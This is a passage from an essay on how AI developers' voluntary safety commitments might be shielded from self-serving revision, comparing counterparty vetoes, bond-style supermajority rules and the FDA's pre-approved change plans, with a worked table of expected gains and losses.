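Boukouras calls his contribution mainly theoretical, and his model concerns two parties who revise a contract together. A developer could adapt the idea by issuing claims that it would have to pay if it weakened a specified promise. A court would have to decide what counted as weakening. This would be fairly easy for a numerical limit but hard for a revision like Meta's, which broadened one rule and softened another. The claim holders would also have no interest in safety itself, and might hope for a revision so that they could collect.

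### When a veto blocks a good change

Any power to refuse a bad revision can also block a good one. Suppose each of 100 people has a veto over a harmless correction, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing it out of confusion or spite. All 100 will agree only about 37 percent of the time, and a group of 1,000 will almost never agree.

The value of a veto depends on how many revisions are bad and how well its holder can identify them. In the earlier hospital example, dropping a valuable promise caused a net loss of 3, while dropping an outdated one brought a net gain of 2. The table uses those figures to compare free revision, a complete ban, and a counterparty with a veto who blocks 80 percent of bad revisions and 30 percent of good ones.

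| Share of proposed revisions that are bad | Free revision | Imperfect counterparty | No revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 80% | −2.0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The imperfect counterparty gives the best average result when between 20 and 70 percent of proposed revisions are bad. Zhu found that 75 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened them, but we can't infer from this what share of developers' revisions are bad, because weakening a useless rule can be a good change. If a bad revision caused a loss of 30 instead of 3, a complete ban would be better than free revision whenever more than about 6 percent of revisions were bad.

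Developers can reduce the number of good revisions that a counterparty blocks. They could require consent only for changes that weaken a commitment, and stay free to add safeguards. If many people held vetoes, a large majority could bind the rest. Governments have used this rule in their bonds because a few holdouts had obstructed settlements that most creditors wanted. Holders of around 75 percent of the debt can often accept new terms for everyone.

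Medical regulation is another model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design. It rates accountability as strong at the US Food and Drug Administration, which can order changes to a device's labelling and withdraw its authorisation. Makers of AI medical devices can also submit a plan for future changes to the agency and, once it approves the plan, make those changes without asking again.

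An AI developer could similarly ask a counterparty to approve in advance a plan for replacing outdated tests or adjusting its monitoring. The developer would need new consent for anything outside the plan, such as deleting a pause commitment. The counterparty would then spend its time on the changes most likely to be self-serving, and the developer could fix a broken test the same day.
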